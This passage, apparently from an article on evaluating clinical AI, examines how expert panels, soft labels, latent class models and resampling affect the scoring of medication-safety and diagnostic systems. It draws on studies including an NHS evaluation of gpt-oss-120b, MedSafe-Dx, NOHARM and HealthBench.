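GPT-4o's overall error rate is much less certain. It was wrong about the first question on roughly 25 of the 126 disputed drugs. If it and the students were both wrong on 5% of the other 500, its errors would double. That is plausible, because a match between one student and GPT-4o is weak evidence that both are right. When the students tried the task on 75 drugs beforehand, their kappa with each other was 0.68 for the first question and 0.33 for the second.

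Socrates and colleagues also report a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.90 for the first question. These figures imply about 70 to 90 errors, so they probably come from scoring GPT-4o against the students' original answers. For the second question, precision was 0.47 and recall was 0.76.

### Judging every flag without knowing its source

A fairer procedure treats all the flags alike. Researchers collect the flags from the panel members, the system and any comparison pharmacists, and merge the duplicates. They shuffle the flags and rewrite them in one plain style, because reviewers could otherwise recognize a model's prose. Reviewers who wrote none of the lists then judge each flag against the vignette without knowing who raised it. The flags they uphold become the new reference list, and the researchers score every participant against it.

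The panel's own entries go through the same review as the AI's flags, so the review can remove problems from the list as well as add them. Reviewers judge a flag about the omeprazole, for example, by the same standard whether a pharmacist on the panel or the AI raised it.

Blinding does not prevent reviewers from being too easily persuaded. Someone who reads that a drug "may accumulate in renal impairment" could accept the point without looking up whether it applies at this dose. Researchers can measure this by adding false flags of their own that sound equally plausible. Suppose the reviewers uphold 30% of these decoys and every real problem. If they also uphold 20 of the system's 46 unmatched flags, the number of real problems among the 46, *r*, satisfies:

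*r* + 0.3 × (46 − *r*) = 20

This gives *r* ≈ 9, so the system's precision is about 0.63 and not 0.74.

A pooled list also favours the systems that contributed to it. A new model tested later will raise some flags that nobody has judged, and these will count as false positives unless reviewers examine them. If the reviewers add any of them to the list, the older systems need new scores. The list will still lack problems that none of the participants noticed, which is a reason to also plant some errors in the vignettes.

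### The NHS study

In all these procedures, experts first judge the case without seeing the system's output. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) used a quicker design in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, with one experienced clinician marking the output while reading it. The study is still valuable because its cases were real patients rather than vignettes.

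The team worked with the records of more than two million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England, and first looked for labels in the records themselves. Within three months, 30.8% of medications changed after medication reviews that doctors had coded as finding a problem, compared with 30.2% after reviews coded as finding none. The codes were evidently almost useless as labels, so the team needed an expert.

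The team chose 300 patients. Computer searches had found known prescribing hazards, such as methotrexate without folic acid, in 100 of them. The other 200 had no such hazard. Of these, 100 had similarly complicated records, and the team chose 50 because the AI system had flagged them and 50 because it had not. The team then excluded 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277. The system was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from August 2025, and it had no access to a drug reference.

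The clinician marked each problem the system reported as correct or incorrect, noted any it had missed, and judged its proposed intervention. By this standard, 206 patients had a problem that needed action and 71 did not.

| | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients with a problem whom the system flagged** | 206 of 206 | 100% |
| **Patients without a problem whom it left alone** | 59 of 71 | 83.1% |
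| **Patients with a problem for whom it listed exactly the right issues** | 121 of 206 | 58.7% |
| **Patients with a problem for whom issues and intervention were both fully right** | 71 of 206 | 34.5% |
| **All patients with a fully correct output** | 130 of 277 | 46.9% |

The 100% sensitivity means only that the system raised at least one flag for every patient who had a problem. In 85 of the 206 patients, it mixed correct issues with wrong ones or missed some. It listed exactly the right issues for the other 121 patients, but its intervention was fully right for only 71 of them.

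Normand and colleagues counted 178 instances of failure and attributed only 25 to false facts, such as the claim that a brand of heart drug contained an opioid. The rest involved poor use of context. For a woman taking ramipril as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet, the system called the second tablet a duplicate, although combining the two is a normal way to reach 3.75 mg. For a frail 80-year-old whose heart drugs had been stopped nine months earlier, it advised restarting all of them. The team judged that 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it.

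Some of these failures came partly from the instructions. The prompt told the system to propose a specific action that would remove the danger, and not to refer the patient without saying what should happen. The clinician then faulted the system in 42 patients for acting before gathering information. In several of these cases, the preferred answer was to consult a specialist.

At least one of the published failures looks more like a marking error than an AI error. The system advised starting a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for a woman with ischaemic heart disease who was not taking one. The study counts this as a mistake because her estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 7.8%, below the 10% at which British guidelines recommend a statin. But that threshold does not apply to patients who already have cardiovascular disease, who should normally be offered a statin whatever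 their score. On the facts given, the flag was sound, although the system's dose was lower than the guidelines advise and the diagnosis in her record may have been wrong.

### How much did the clinician lean on the system?

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. In a test like this one, it causes incorporation bias, which arises when the people who set the labels have seen the output under test. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman list incorporation bias among five main kinds of bias in studies of diagnostic tests. The clinician in the NHS study often corrected the system, but found no problem in any of the 59 patients it had left unflagged. On whether a patient had any problem at all, the kappa between the clinician and the system works out at 0.88, higher than most kappas between clinicians who judge medication problems separately.

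Normand and colleagues tried to estimate the anchoring from the system's inconsistency. They ran it ten times on each patient. If it flagged a patient on the first run, later runs did the same 96.4% of the time. If it did not, later runs agreed only 62.9% of the time. They applied these rates to the 206 patients with a problem and the 71 without, which gives 243 expected correct answers, or 87.8%, and treated this as a ceiling on the system's accuracy. Because the clinician agreed with 95.7% of its answers, they concluded that anchoring had added at least 7.9 percentage points to the agreement rate.

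The calculation has a small flaw in that it applies the rates to the wrong groups. The rates describe patients whom the system did or did not flag, so they should be applied to the 218 it flagged and the 59 it did not, which gives 89.3%. The larger flaw is that the calculation wrongly treats agreement between two runs as an upper limit on accuracy.

Suppose the system flags a particular patient with probability *p* on every run. Two runs agree if both flag the patient or neither does:

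Repeat agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Accuracy compares a run with a fixed label, not with another run that may itself be the odd one out. If the correct label is whatever the system says most often, the chance that a run is right is:

Best attainable accuracy = max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

| Chance that the system flags the patient | Two runs agree | Best attainable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
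| **0.6** | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| **0.8** | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| **0.9** | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| **1.0** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy and repeat agreement are equal only when the system is certain or its answer is a coin toss. Otherwise accuracy can be higher without any help from the clinician.

The real ceiling depends on how the inconsistency is spread over the patients. If the system always gave the same answer for most of them and answered at random, with even odds, for the rest, the ceiling is 87.8%, as Normand and colleagues calculated. If it was equally inconsistent for all of them, the ceiling is the value of *p* for which *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.878, which is 93.5%. With the corrected weights, the range is 89.3% to 94.3%.

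The observed 95.7% is above both ranges, but its 95% confidence interval starts at 92.6%. Anchoring may therefore explain most of the 7.9-point gap, or the gap may come largely from the faulty ceiling and chance, so 7.9 points is not a minimum.

The method can also underestimate anchoring. If a system gave identical answers on every run, its ceiling would be 100%, and the estimated anchoring would be zero even if the clinician had approved everything without reading it.

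A more direct test would have the clinician list the problems for a random subset of patients before seeing the system's output. If the clinician found problems in a larger share of unflagged patients in this subset than in the rest, or listed more problems per patient that the system had missed, the difference would measure the anchoring. Normand and colleagues explain that only clinicians who already had access to the data could take part, and that several blinded reviewers would have been impractical for 277 patients.

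The searches for prescribing hazards provide a partial check, because they did not use the system's output. The clinician disagreed with 30% of the hazards the searches found. In the 52 patients where the clinician agreed that the hazard needed action, the system had reported it in 43 (83%). This is probably a better estimate of how often the system finds a given problem than the 100%, although the clinician could still see the system's output when confirming each hazard.

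Anchoring probably makes the 46.9% too high, since a clinician working alone would have been more likely to notice what the system left out. But with only one clinician, we can't tell how much of the figure reflects that person's standards. A colleague who accepted more of the minor flags, or marked the statin differently, would have passed more outputs.

The clinician's marks then became the reference for other models, which recreates the problem of the unreviewed pharmacist. The team used gpt-oss-120b to turn the marks into lists of issues and interventions, and a language model scored six model configurations against them. The configuration the clinician had reviewed scored highest, at 0.459 out of 1, ahead of the same model with more reasoning effort (0.435) and Google's MedGemma (0.239). Any real problem that only MedGemma flagged would count as a false positive, because the clinician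 never saw its output. This may not fully explain the gap to MedGemma, but the narrow lead over the same model with more reasoning effort could easily be a result of the method. MedGemma's lead over the general model it was built from (0.196) is more reliable, since the clinician reviewed neither.

### When clinicians defend the answers marked wrong

Complaints about marking can still lead to better labels if whoever investigates them also checks the answers that passed. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tests diagnosis, not medication errors. A model reads what an invented patient has told a family doctor and decides whether the patient needs more than routine care. The original labels came from a public dataset that gives each disease a single severity. Clinicians who reviewed the models' answers noticed that many of those marked as failures looked reasonable.

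The developers then audited 150 cases in full. They compared the old labels with new judgements backed by medical literature, and the two disagreed on 37 of the 142 cases that had a clear answer. In 25 of these, the old label was based on the disease alone, without considering the patient's circumstances. For example, anaemia was labelled benign even in someone on a blood thinner with black stools, which suggest internal bleeding.

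Only 57% of the answers that had been penalized as dangerous misses under the old labels were unsafe under the new judgements. For GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the stronger models, the figure was one in nine. But the audit also found that 43% of the unsafe answers had passed or gone unscored. If the developers had reviewed only the marked failures, they would have removed the mistaken penalties but missed these unsafe answers, and every model's score would have risen.

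The developers replaced the labels with written rules, froze them and tested them on 250 new cases against pass criteria fixed in advance. The rules failed three criteria, mostly because of one group of cases. They removed that group and drew another 250 cases, on which the rules matched the new judgements 96.6% of the time. The models ranked first and second on the old leaderboard came 9th and 19th of 20 on the new one, although it included many newer models. The model from the NHS study, gpt-oss-120b, came 17th, so its failures with real patients are a poor guide to how the best current systems would perform.

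The new labels also have an incorporation problem, because three of the AI models on the leaderboard helped to draft or test the rules. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which rank second and fourth, wrote the judgements used to test the rules. The developers drafted the rules with help from Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks first. Cortico Health Technologies marks all three results as provisional until clinicians have checked the labels. The reviewing models did not see the old labels or the patient's true condition, but all three models could still score too well by repeating mistakes in the rules.

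## What can be done when the panel remains uncertain?

Panel members may still disagree about the woman's metformin after checking every fact and hearing each other's reasons. If two of the three object to it, a majority vote gives it the same label as the clarithromycin, which all three object to. A system then loses the same number of marks for missing either problem.

Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed 318 studies and found only 16 in which panel members said how certain they were, for example as a percentage or on a scale from 1 to 10. In some of those 16, researchers used the answers to exclude the patients about whom the panel was least certain.

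### What a forced yes or no does to the scores

Forcing a panel to label each patient as diseased or not distorts scores even when the panel reasons perfectly, as Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2019) show in *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias*. In their example, 400 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The panel sees the results of two imperfect tests, one 80% accurate and the other 90%. It correctly calculates each patient's probability of disease and labels everyone above 50% as diseased.

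| Results the panel sees | Patients | Probability of disease | Truly diseased | Forced label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both tests positive** | 300 | 96% | 288 | Yes |
| **Only the better test positive** | 120 | 60% | 72 | Yes |
| **Only the weaker test positive** | 140 | 23% | 32 | No |
| **Both tests negative** | 440 | 2% | 8 | No |

The forced labels misclassify 60 healthy patients as diseased and 40 diseased patients as healthy. A new test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80% then appears to have a sensitivity of 71.4% and a specificity of 75.9%.

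Jenniskens and colleagues then varied the panel's information and the prevalence of the disease. When the panel had four tests, each 70% accurate, and 20% of patients had the disease, the new test's sensitivity appeared to be 60% instead of 80%. More tests or better ones reduced the error, but prevalence had an irregular effect. By their formulas, the apparent sensitivity is 66% at a prevalence of 10%, 60% at 20% and 70% at 40%. The dip at 20% comes from the panel's 50% cut-off for classifying a patient as diseased. Patients with three positive results out of four have a 38% probability of disease when prevalence is 10% and 58% when it is 20%, so the panel classifies them all as healthy in the first case and diseased in the second.

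Dropping the uncertain patients can make a system look more accurate than it is, because cases that divide experts are often harder for the system too. Suppose a system is right on 90% of the 70 cases on which a panel agrees and on 60% of the 30 on which it splits. Its accuracy is 81% on all 100 cases but 90% if researchers drop the split ones. The higher figure leaves out cases like the metformin one, which a hospital would still have to handle. In the 1,000-patient example, leaving out the two middle groups would bring the apparent sensitivity closer to the truth, raising it to 77.6%, but only because the invented test is equally accurate for every patient.

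### Keeping the split

A soft label keeps the spread of opinion instead of a single verdict. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) argue for keeping disagreement in the data, an approach they call perspectivism. If one panel member in three lists the omeprazole, the woman's soft labels are 1 for the clarithromycin, 0.67 for the metformin and 0.33 for the omeprazole. Recall and precision then add up shares of votes instead of whole problems:

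- Soft recall = vote shares of the listed problems that the system reported / vote shares of all listed problems
- Soft precision = vote shares of the listed problems that the system reported / number of problems the system reported

A system that reports the clarithromycin and the metformin scores 1.67/2 = 0.83 on both. Against the majority's list it would score 1.00 on both.

Even the best system can't score 100% against a divided panel. If the system has to answer yes or no for each of the three problems and earns credit equal to the share of members who agree with its answer, its highest possible average is (1 + 0.67 + 0.67)/3 = 0.78. A study that uses soft labels should report this maximum next to the score. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that when certainty in the labels is low, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If every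 case split the panel evenly, any set of answers would earn 50%, so it helps to report scores separately for cases with high and low agreement.

Soft labels matter most for systems that report probabilities. Suppose one system gives a 60% chance that the metformin is a problem and another gives 99%. Against a forced "yes", their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.0001 (lower is better). Averaged over the three members' own answers, the errors are 0.23 and 0.33, so the more cautious system scores better. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes forced labels' favoring of overconfident models as a hidden selection bias.

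Whether a soft label makes sense depends on why the members disagree. If two of three pharmacists overlook a dangerous interaction, its soft label is 0.33, although all three would agree it was a problem once they saw it. It's better to let members vote on a pooled list of the problems they found first, and to use soft labels only for the disagreements that remain. Three votes also give only a rough estimate of how pharmacists in general would vote. If 90% of all pharmacists would object to a prescription, a panel of three will contain at least one dissenter 27% of the time.

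Soft labels don't remove the bias that Jenniskens and colleagues found, either. If researchers weight each of the 1,000 patients by the panel's probability of disease, the new test's apparent sensitivity is 69.1%, slightly worse than with forced labels. Within each group, this method treats patients who test positive on the new test and those who test negative as equally likely to have the disease, although a positive result makes disease more likely.

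The probabilities do contain enough information to recover the true value. On average, the new test flags 232.8 of the 300 patients with two positive results and 92.8 of the 440 with none. If Se is its sensitivity and *f* the share of healthy patients it flags:

288 × Se + 12 × *f* = 232.8

8 × Se + 432 × *f* = 92.8

The only solution is Se = 0.80 and *f* = 0.20. This requires correct probabilities from the panel and independent errors.

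### Estimating each member's error rates

A panel's answers can also show which members are more reliable, even if nobody knows the right labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for this with patient records in mind. It alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the raters:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for every case.
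2. Compare each member's answers with the labels to estimate how often that member is right.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to the members who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose a senior pharmacist and two trainees judge 1,000 medication orders, half of which contain a real problem. For simplicity, assume each person is as likely to miss a real problem as to flag an order that has none.

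| Who disagrees | Orders |
|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 470 |
| **The senior pharmacist, with both trainees** | 110 |
| **Trainee A, with the other two** | 210 |
| **Trainee B, with the other two** | 210 |

The senior pharmacist matches the majority on 89% of orders and each trainee on 79%. When she stands alone, the probability that she is right is therefore:

0.89 × 0.21² / (0.89 × 0.21² + 0.11 × 0.79²) = 0.36

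The labels still lean towards the trainees, but less than they would under a plain vote. This changes everyone's estimated accuracy, and the next two rounds raise the probability that the senior pharmacist is right to 0.46 and then 0.50. It settles at 0.78, with an estimated accuracy of 95% for the senior pharmacist and 70% for each trainee. The method's labels now differ from the majority vote on all 110 orders. If the estimates are correct, its labels are right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the majority vote.

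The agreement rates between pairs support this reversal. The senior pharmacist agrees with each trainee on 68% of orders, while the trainees agree with each other on only 58%. If the trainees were the accurate ones, they should agree with each other more often. The method also works with more than two categories, such as grades of harm, where it estimates, for example, how often each member calls a serious error moderate.

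### Two judges and two populations

Dawid and Skene's method is a latent class model, which treats the truth as a hidden category and infers it from the pattern of answers. With yes-or-no answers, it normally needs at least three raters. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply them to two populations and the disease is more common in one than in the other.

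In a medication study, the two tests could be the panel and the AI system. Suppose both judge 2,000 ordinary ward orders and 2,000 orders from vignettes:

| | Both flag | Only the panel flags | Only the system flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ward** | 153 | 117 | 187 | 1,543 |
| **Vignettes** | 725 | 225 | 175 | 875 |

One population provides three independent counts, since the fourth follows from the total. The five unknowns are the prevalence and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. A second population adds three counts but only one unknown, its prevalence, so six counts determine six unknowns. If both judges do better than chance, the solution here is a prevalence of 10% on the ward and 50% in the vignettes, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for the panel, and a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 for the system.

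*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) examines the assumptions behind this approach. Each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, and the two tests must err independently. Both assumptions are doubtful here, because a panel may judge vignettes differently from ward orders and a language model may make the same mistakes as the panel.

### When members share mistakes

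Latent class models treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, so they can overestimate the accuracy of panelists who share habits. Suppose two pharmacists and a doctor are each right on 80% of orders, but the pharmacists trained together and automatically give the same answer on half of the orders. The pharmacists then agree with each other on 84% of orders, while the doctor agrees with each of them on 68%. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate the pharmacists' accuracy at 91% and the doctor's at 72%. When the doctor disagreed with both pharmacists, the method would give a 98% probability that the pharmacists were right, but they would be right in only 60% of those cases.

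In *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, Torrance (1994) found the same pattern, in which two raters with shared errors look too accurate and an independent third looks too inaccurate. This may not be detectable from the data. Three members' yes-or-no answers provide seven independent counts, and the model has seven unknowns, so in this example it reproduces every count exactly. A fourth member raises the counts to 15 and the unknowns to nine, which allows some testing of the assumption. Even then, models with different patterns of shared error can fit similar data about equally well but give different estimates of each member's accuracy.

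Defenders of latent class models reply that simpler methods also make assumptions. A majority vote, for example, gives every member equal weight and treats the result as certain. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* shows that adding tests to a fixed rule for combining them can make classification worse, and it favours latent class models because they allow for each test's accuracy. This is a fair criticism of fixed rules, but the independence assumption in latent class models may still be false.

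Researchers can also fit the model with several amounts of shared error and report the range of results. In the example, the doctor's estimated accuracy would range from 72% with no shared error to 80% with the correct amount. If two AI systems rank the same across that range, the assumed amount matters little for comparing them. Planted errors provide a firmer check, because researchers can count how often two panel members miss the same planted error.

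Panels of AI judges can also share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine leading language models as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. Together, they provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Refining the model does not help when a question has no single correct answer. If the family doctor consistently follows the FDA on metformin while her colleagues follow the EMA, the model will count her answers as errors and reduce her weight, even though she has correctly applied a respectable guideline. The spread of the panel's opinions describes such cases better than an estimated correct answer does.

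### Skin conditions with several plausible answers

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) measured how much this kind of uncertainty matters for AI systems that identify skin conditions from photographs. Their test set had 1,939 cases and 419 possible conditions. At least three dermatologists examined each case and listed the diagnoses they considered possible, in order of confidence.

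The usual method combines these lists into one label. Each dermatologist's first choice gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, with ties sharing a weight, and the condition with the highest total becomes the label. In one published case, four of six dermatologists listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and five listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Haemangioma becomes the label because its total is 2.83, compared with 2.33 for melanoma. One AI system named three possible conditions, including haemangioma but not melanoma, and the usual scoring would count that as correct.

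Stutz and colleagues replaced the single label with 1,000 random draws. Each draw shifted the weights somewhat, and they scored the system against the condition that then had the highest weight. The system that left out melanoma was right in 70% of draws under one statistical model and 52% under another. A system that named both conditions was right in at least 99%.

For at least a quarter of the test cases, there was significant doubt about which condition should rank first. Accuracy over the whole test set differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, which is at least as large as the gap between many competing systems. When systems had to name exactly the two or three most plausible conditions, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four systems changed.

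The size of these effects depends on a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists. The data don't determine this setting, so Stutz and colleagues tried several values. Less trust lowered the measured accuracy, and complete trust would restore the single label. The four-point range comes from a medium setting, so it shows roughly how large the problem could be and isn't a fixed property of the test.

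Two dermatologists later reviewed some of the most uncertain cases. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information and inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. More discussion would not have settled such cases.

Voted labels can also make a system's own statements of uncertainty unreliable. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) studied systems that give a set of answers meant to include the right one with a specified probability. When they used voted labels to set that probability at 72%, the sets fell short of it by 10% on average when checked against the experts' own annotations.

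### Putting both uncertainties into a score

A score depends on which cases the authors happened to write and on who happened to sit on the panel. The 61% for Singapore pharmacists working with Claude illustrates the uncertainty from cases. If the 91 errors were independent, the standard error would be:

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 91) = 0.051

The 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 70%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. But the errors came in 40 vignettes, an average of 2.275 per vignette, and someone who misreads a patient's kidney function may miss several dosing errors at once. If results within a vignette have a correlation of 0.2, an assumed value, the 91 errors carry the information of about 73 independent ones:

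91 / (1 + (2.275 − 1) × 0.2) ≈ 73

The interval widens to about 49% to 71%. Even this interval is too narrow for the pharmacists' score, because only six pharmacists took part and they differed widely.

Resampling gives a similar interval without assuming a correlation. Researchers draw 40 vignettes at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They do this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two systems, they score both on the same draws.

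The choice of panel also adds uncertainty. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), the source of the dermatology data, compared two panels of three dermatologists. The panels agreed on the main diagnosis in 71% of cases, compared with 58% for one dermatologist from each panel. Replacing one panel with the other would have changed more than a quarter of the labels.

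Researchers can estimate the effect on a score by resampling the panel members. Suppose that the pharmacist and the kidney specialist object to the woman's metformin, that only the pharmacist lists the omeprazole, and that a system reports the clarithromycin and the metformin. Drawing three members from the three, with repeats allowed, and taking a majority vote each time gives three possible lists:

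| Reference list | Share of draws | System's recall | System's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clarithromycin and metformin** | 48% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Clarithromycin only** | 26% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **All three problems** | 26% | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The original panel would have given the system a perfect score, but about half of the resampled panels would not. In a full study, researchers would resample both the members and the vignettes on every repetition. This requires every member's private answers on every case, which aren't all available when a panel uses a tie-breaker. Resampling can't reproduce the outcome of a discussion, so if a panel settles disputes by talking, researchers need a second panel for comparison. Three members are too few for a reliable estimate, and resampling can't reveal a mistake that all the members share.

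The uncertainties from the cases and the panel combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With the equivalent of 73 errors, the standard error from the cases is 5.7 percentage points. If changing the panel moves the score with a standard deviation of 4 points, the total standard error is √(5.7² + 4²) = 7.0 points, which gives an interval of roughly 47% to 75%. Ten times as many vignettes would reduce the standard error from the cases to 1.8 points, but the total would fall only to 4.4 points if the same three people's habits affected every label.

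### More cases or more experts?

Suppose a study can collect 300 expert judgements. Each expert is right 80% of the time, all errors are independent, and the study compares two systems whose true accuracy on yes-or-no questions is 90% and 80%.

| Design | Better system's measured accuracy | Other system's measured accuracy | Measured gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **300 cases, 1 expert each** | 74% | 68% | 6.0 points | 2.9 points |
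| **100 cases, 3 experts each** | 82% | 74% | 7.9 points | 5.0 points |
| **60 cases, 5 experts each** | 85% | 77% | 8.8 points | 6.5 points |

Using one expert per case is best for deciding which system is better, because the measured difference in accuracy is then about twice its standard error. However, it gives the worst estimate of how accurate either system is, since a system that is 90% accurate appears to be 74% accurate. Using more experts per case brings the measured accuracy closer to the truth, but by less if the experts make the same mistakes.

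Larger simulations also support using more cases when models are scored by accuracy. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated tests using patterns of disagreement from real ratings of online comments and chatbot conversations. In each test, one model answered like the human raters and another did the same with noise added. The researchers looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to reliably tell the two apart. They scored the models by accuracy against the most common answer and by total variation, which measures how far the distribution of a model's answers is from that of the raters' answers.

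| Type of rating | Ratings needed for accuracy (raters per item) | Ratings needed for total variation (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic comments** | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| **Chatbot safety** | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| **Offensive language** | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |

Using a fixed number of ratings on too few items can make it harder to identify the better model. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings of toxic comments, the better model had higher accuracy in 86% of runs when each item had one rater, but in only 41% when 25 items had 100 raters each. But for one set of tweets with 12 possible answers, the best design for comparing accuracy had 100 raters per item.

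Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. They add that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if researchers choose the right balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item. A medication panel should apply this advice with care. Pandita and colleagues did not check their results against newly collected data, and their simulated raters had no lasting habits or shared training. Each simulated model also gave as many answers per item as there were raters, whereas most studies run an AI system once. When the team judged designs by the width of the confidence interval, total variation did best with ten or fewer raters per item.

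The system's answers can also vary from run to run. Homan, Korn and colleagues point out in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that estimates of a model's reliability are usually based on a few answers per item at most. Repeated runs cost less than expert time, so there is little reason to skip them.

Experts also need time to write a vignette about a patient on 13 drugs, which the 300-judgement example doesn't count. Including that time makes getting extra opinions on existing vignettes more worthwhile than it appears from the table. A sensible compromise is for three experts to label every vignette and ten or more to label a small random sample. The full set provides enough cases to compare systems, and the sample shows how widely opinion varies and how often a different three experts would have produced a different list.

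## Can a panel judge a model that knows more than its members?

Adding experts to a panel helps measure how much opinion varies, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has. Suppose a panel answers yes-or-no questions about medication orders correctly 90% of the time, and a system's errors are independent of the panel's.

| System's true accuracy | Accuracy against the panel's labels | Disagreements in which the panel is right |
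|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 66% | 79% |
| **90%** | 82% | 50% |
| **98%** | 88% | 16% |

When the system is as good as the panel, each is right in half of their disagreements. When the best system disagrees with the panel, the panel is usually wrong. Researchers who have only the panel's labels can't tell these cases apart, because a weaker system can match the best one's score by repeating some of the panel's mistakes.

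### Recognizing an answer one did not produce

A sceptic could conclude that the panel now measures only how closely a system's answers resemble those of a few particular experts. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) raise the related concern that researchers who reduce physicians' labels to a single correct answer can't distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of the physicians.

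Experts can often recognize a good answer that they would not have produced. This is most plausible when they can check the evidence. If a system reports that metformin can lower vitamin B12 and that the woman has had no B12 test for six years, a pharmacist who had not thought of this can confirm both points in minutes. If the system instead recommends keeping the woman on 2 g of metformin because her infection is mild and her diabetes is hard to control, the pharmacist can check those facts, but not whether the system has weighed them better than she would. The pharmacist may also accept a bad argument because it is well written.

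Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark in which experts only have to recognize good answers, so a specialist can give a high rating to a test they would not have thought of. Its 100 core cases are based on questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Eight language models generated both good and bad suggestions for managing each case, and the team merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 options, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every option for a case from 1 to 9 on an adapted RAND/UCLA scale, without seeing one another's ratings.

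The three ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the options judged appropriate or inappropriate. That figure seems to leave out options in the uncertain middle of the scale, where specialists probably differ most.

The benchmark penalizes unexpected answers less than a reference list does. Precision counts only recommendations that match a rated option, so a recommendation that nobody rated is neither credited nor penalized, whether it is good or dangerous. The options came from models released by 2025, so newer systems may increasingly recommend things that the specialists never rated.

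Wu and colleagues tested 24 AI systems. The systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so the results depend heavily on how complete the specialists expected the advice to be.

In a randomized part of the study, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for some of the cases. Those with access to an AI model did better than those without, but scored below many AI systems working alone. By the specialists' standards, these systems gave better advice than generalists, but the study can't show that they outperform specialists because no specialists took the test.

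Its results also suggest that people don't always use a good answer when they see one. The physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that the AI had given them. Including them all would have raised the physicians' scores above the AI's. Some may have thought the extra steps too obvious to write down. Specialists who have to rate every option separately are less likely to pass over one.

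### How far physicians agree about AI answers

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which involved 262 physicians, tests chatbots on health conversations. In one part, physicians decide whether a reply meets a criterion, such as sending someone to emergency care when necessary. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 of the physicians. In nearly all cases, two physicians judged the same reply on the same criterion, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time.

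That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time and two of them would often agree by chance. Kappa works out at about 0.38. A second physician agreed with about 86% of "met" judgments but only about 52% of "not met" judgments. A developer who wants to know where a chatbot fails therefore has to rely on the "not met" judgments, which other physicians confirm less often.

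HealthBench also has an AI grader, GPT-4.1, which agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Its macro F1 against the physicians' labels, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", is 0.709. The same average for two physicians is (0.86 + 0.52)/2 = 0.69. HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75% both between physicians and between physicians and the model.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when medical knowledge itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain.

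The physicians were judging replies, and two who would choose different metformin doses for the woman may still agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. The last figure therefore doesn't mean that a panel would agree about her metformin. The figures do support stating in the vignette why she takes omeprazole. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so much of the rest could be inconsistency in individual physicians' judgments.

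### AI graders

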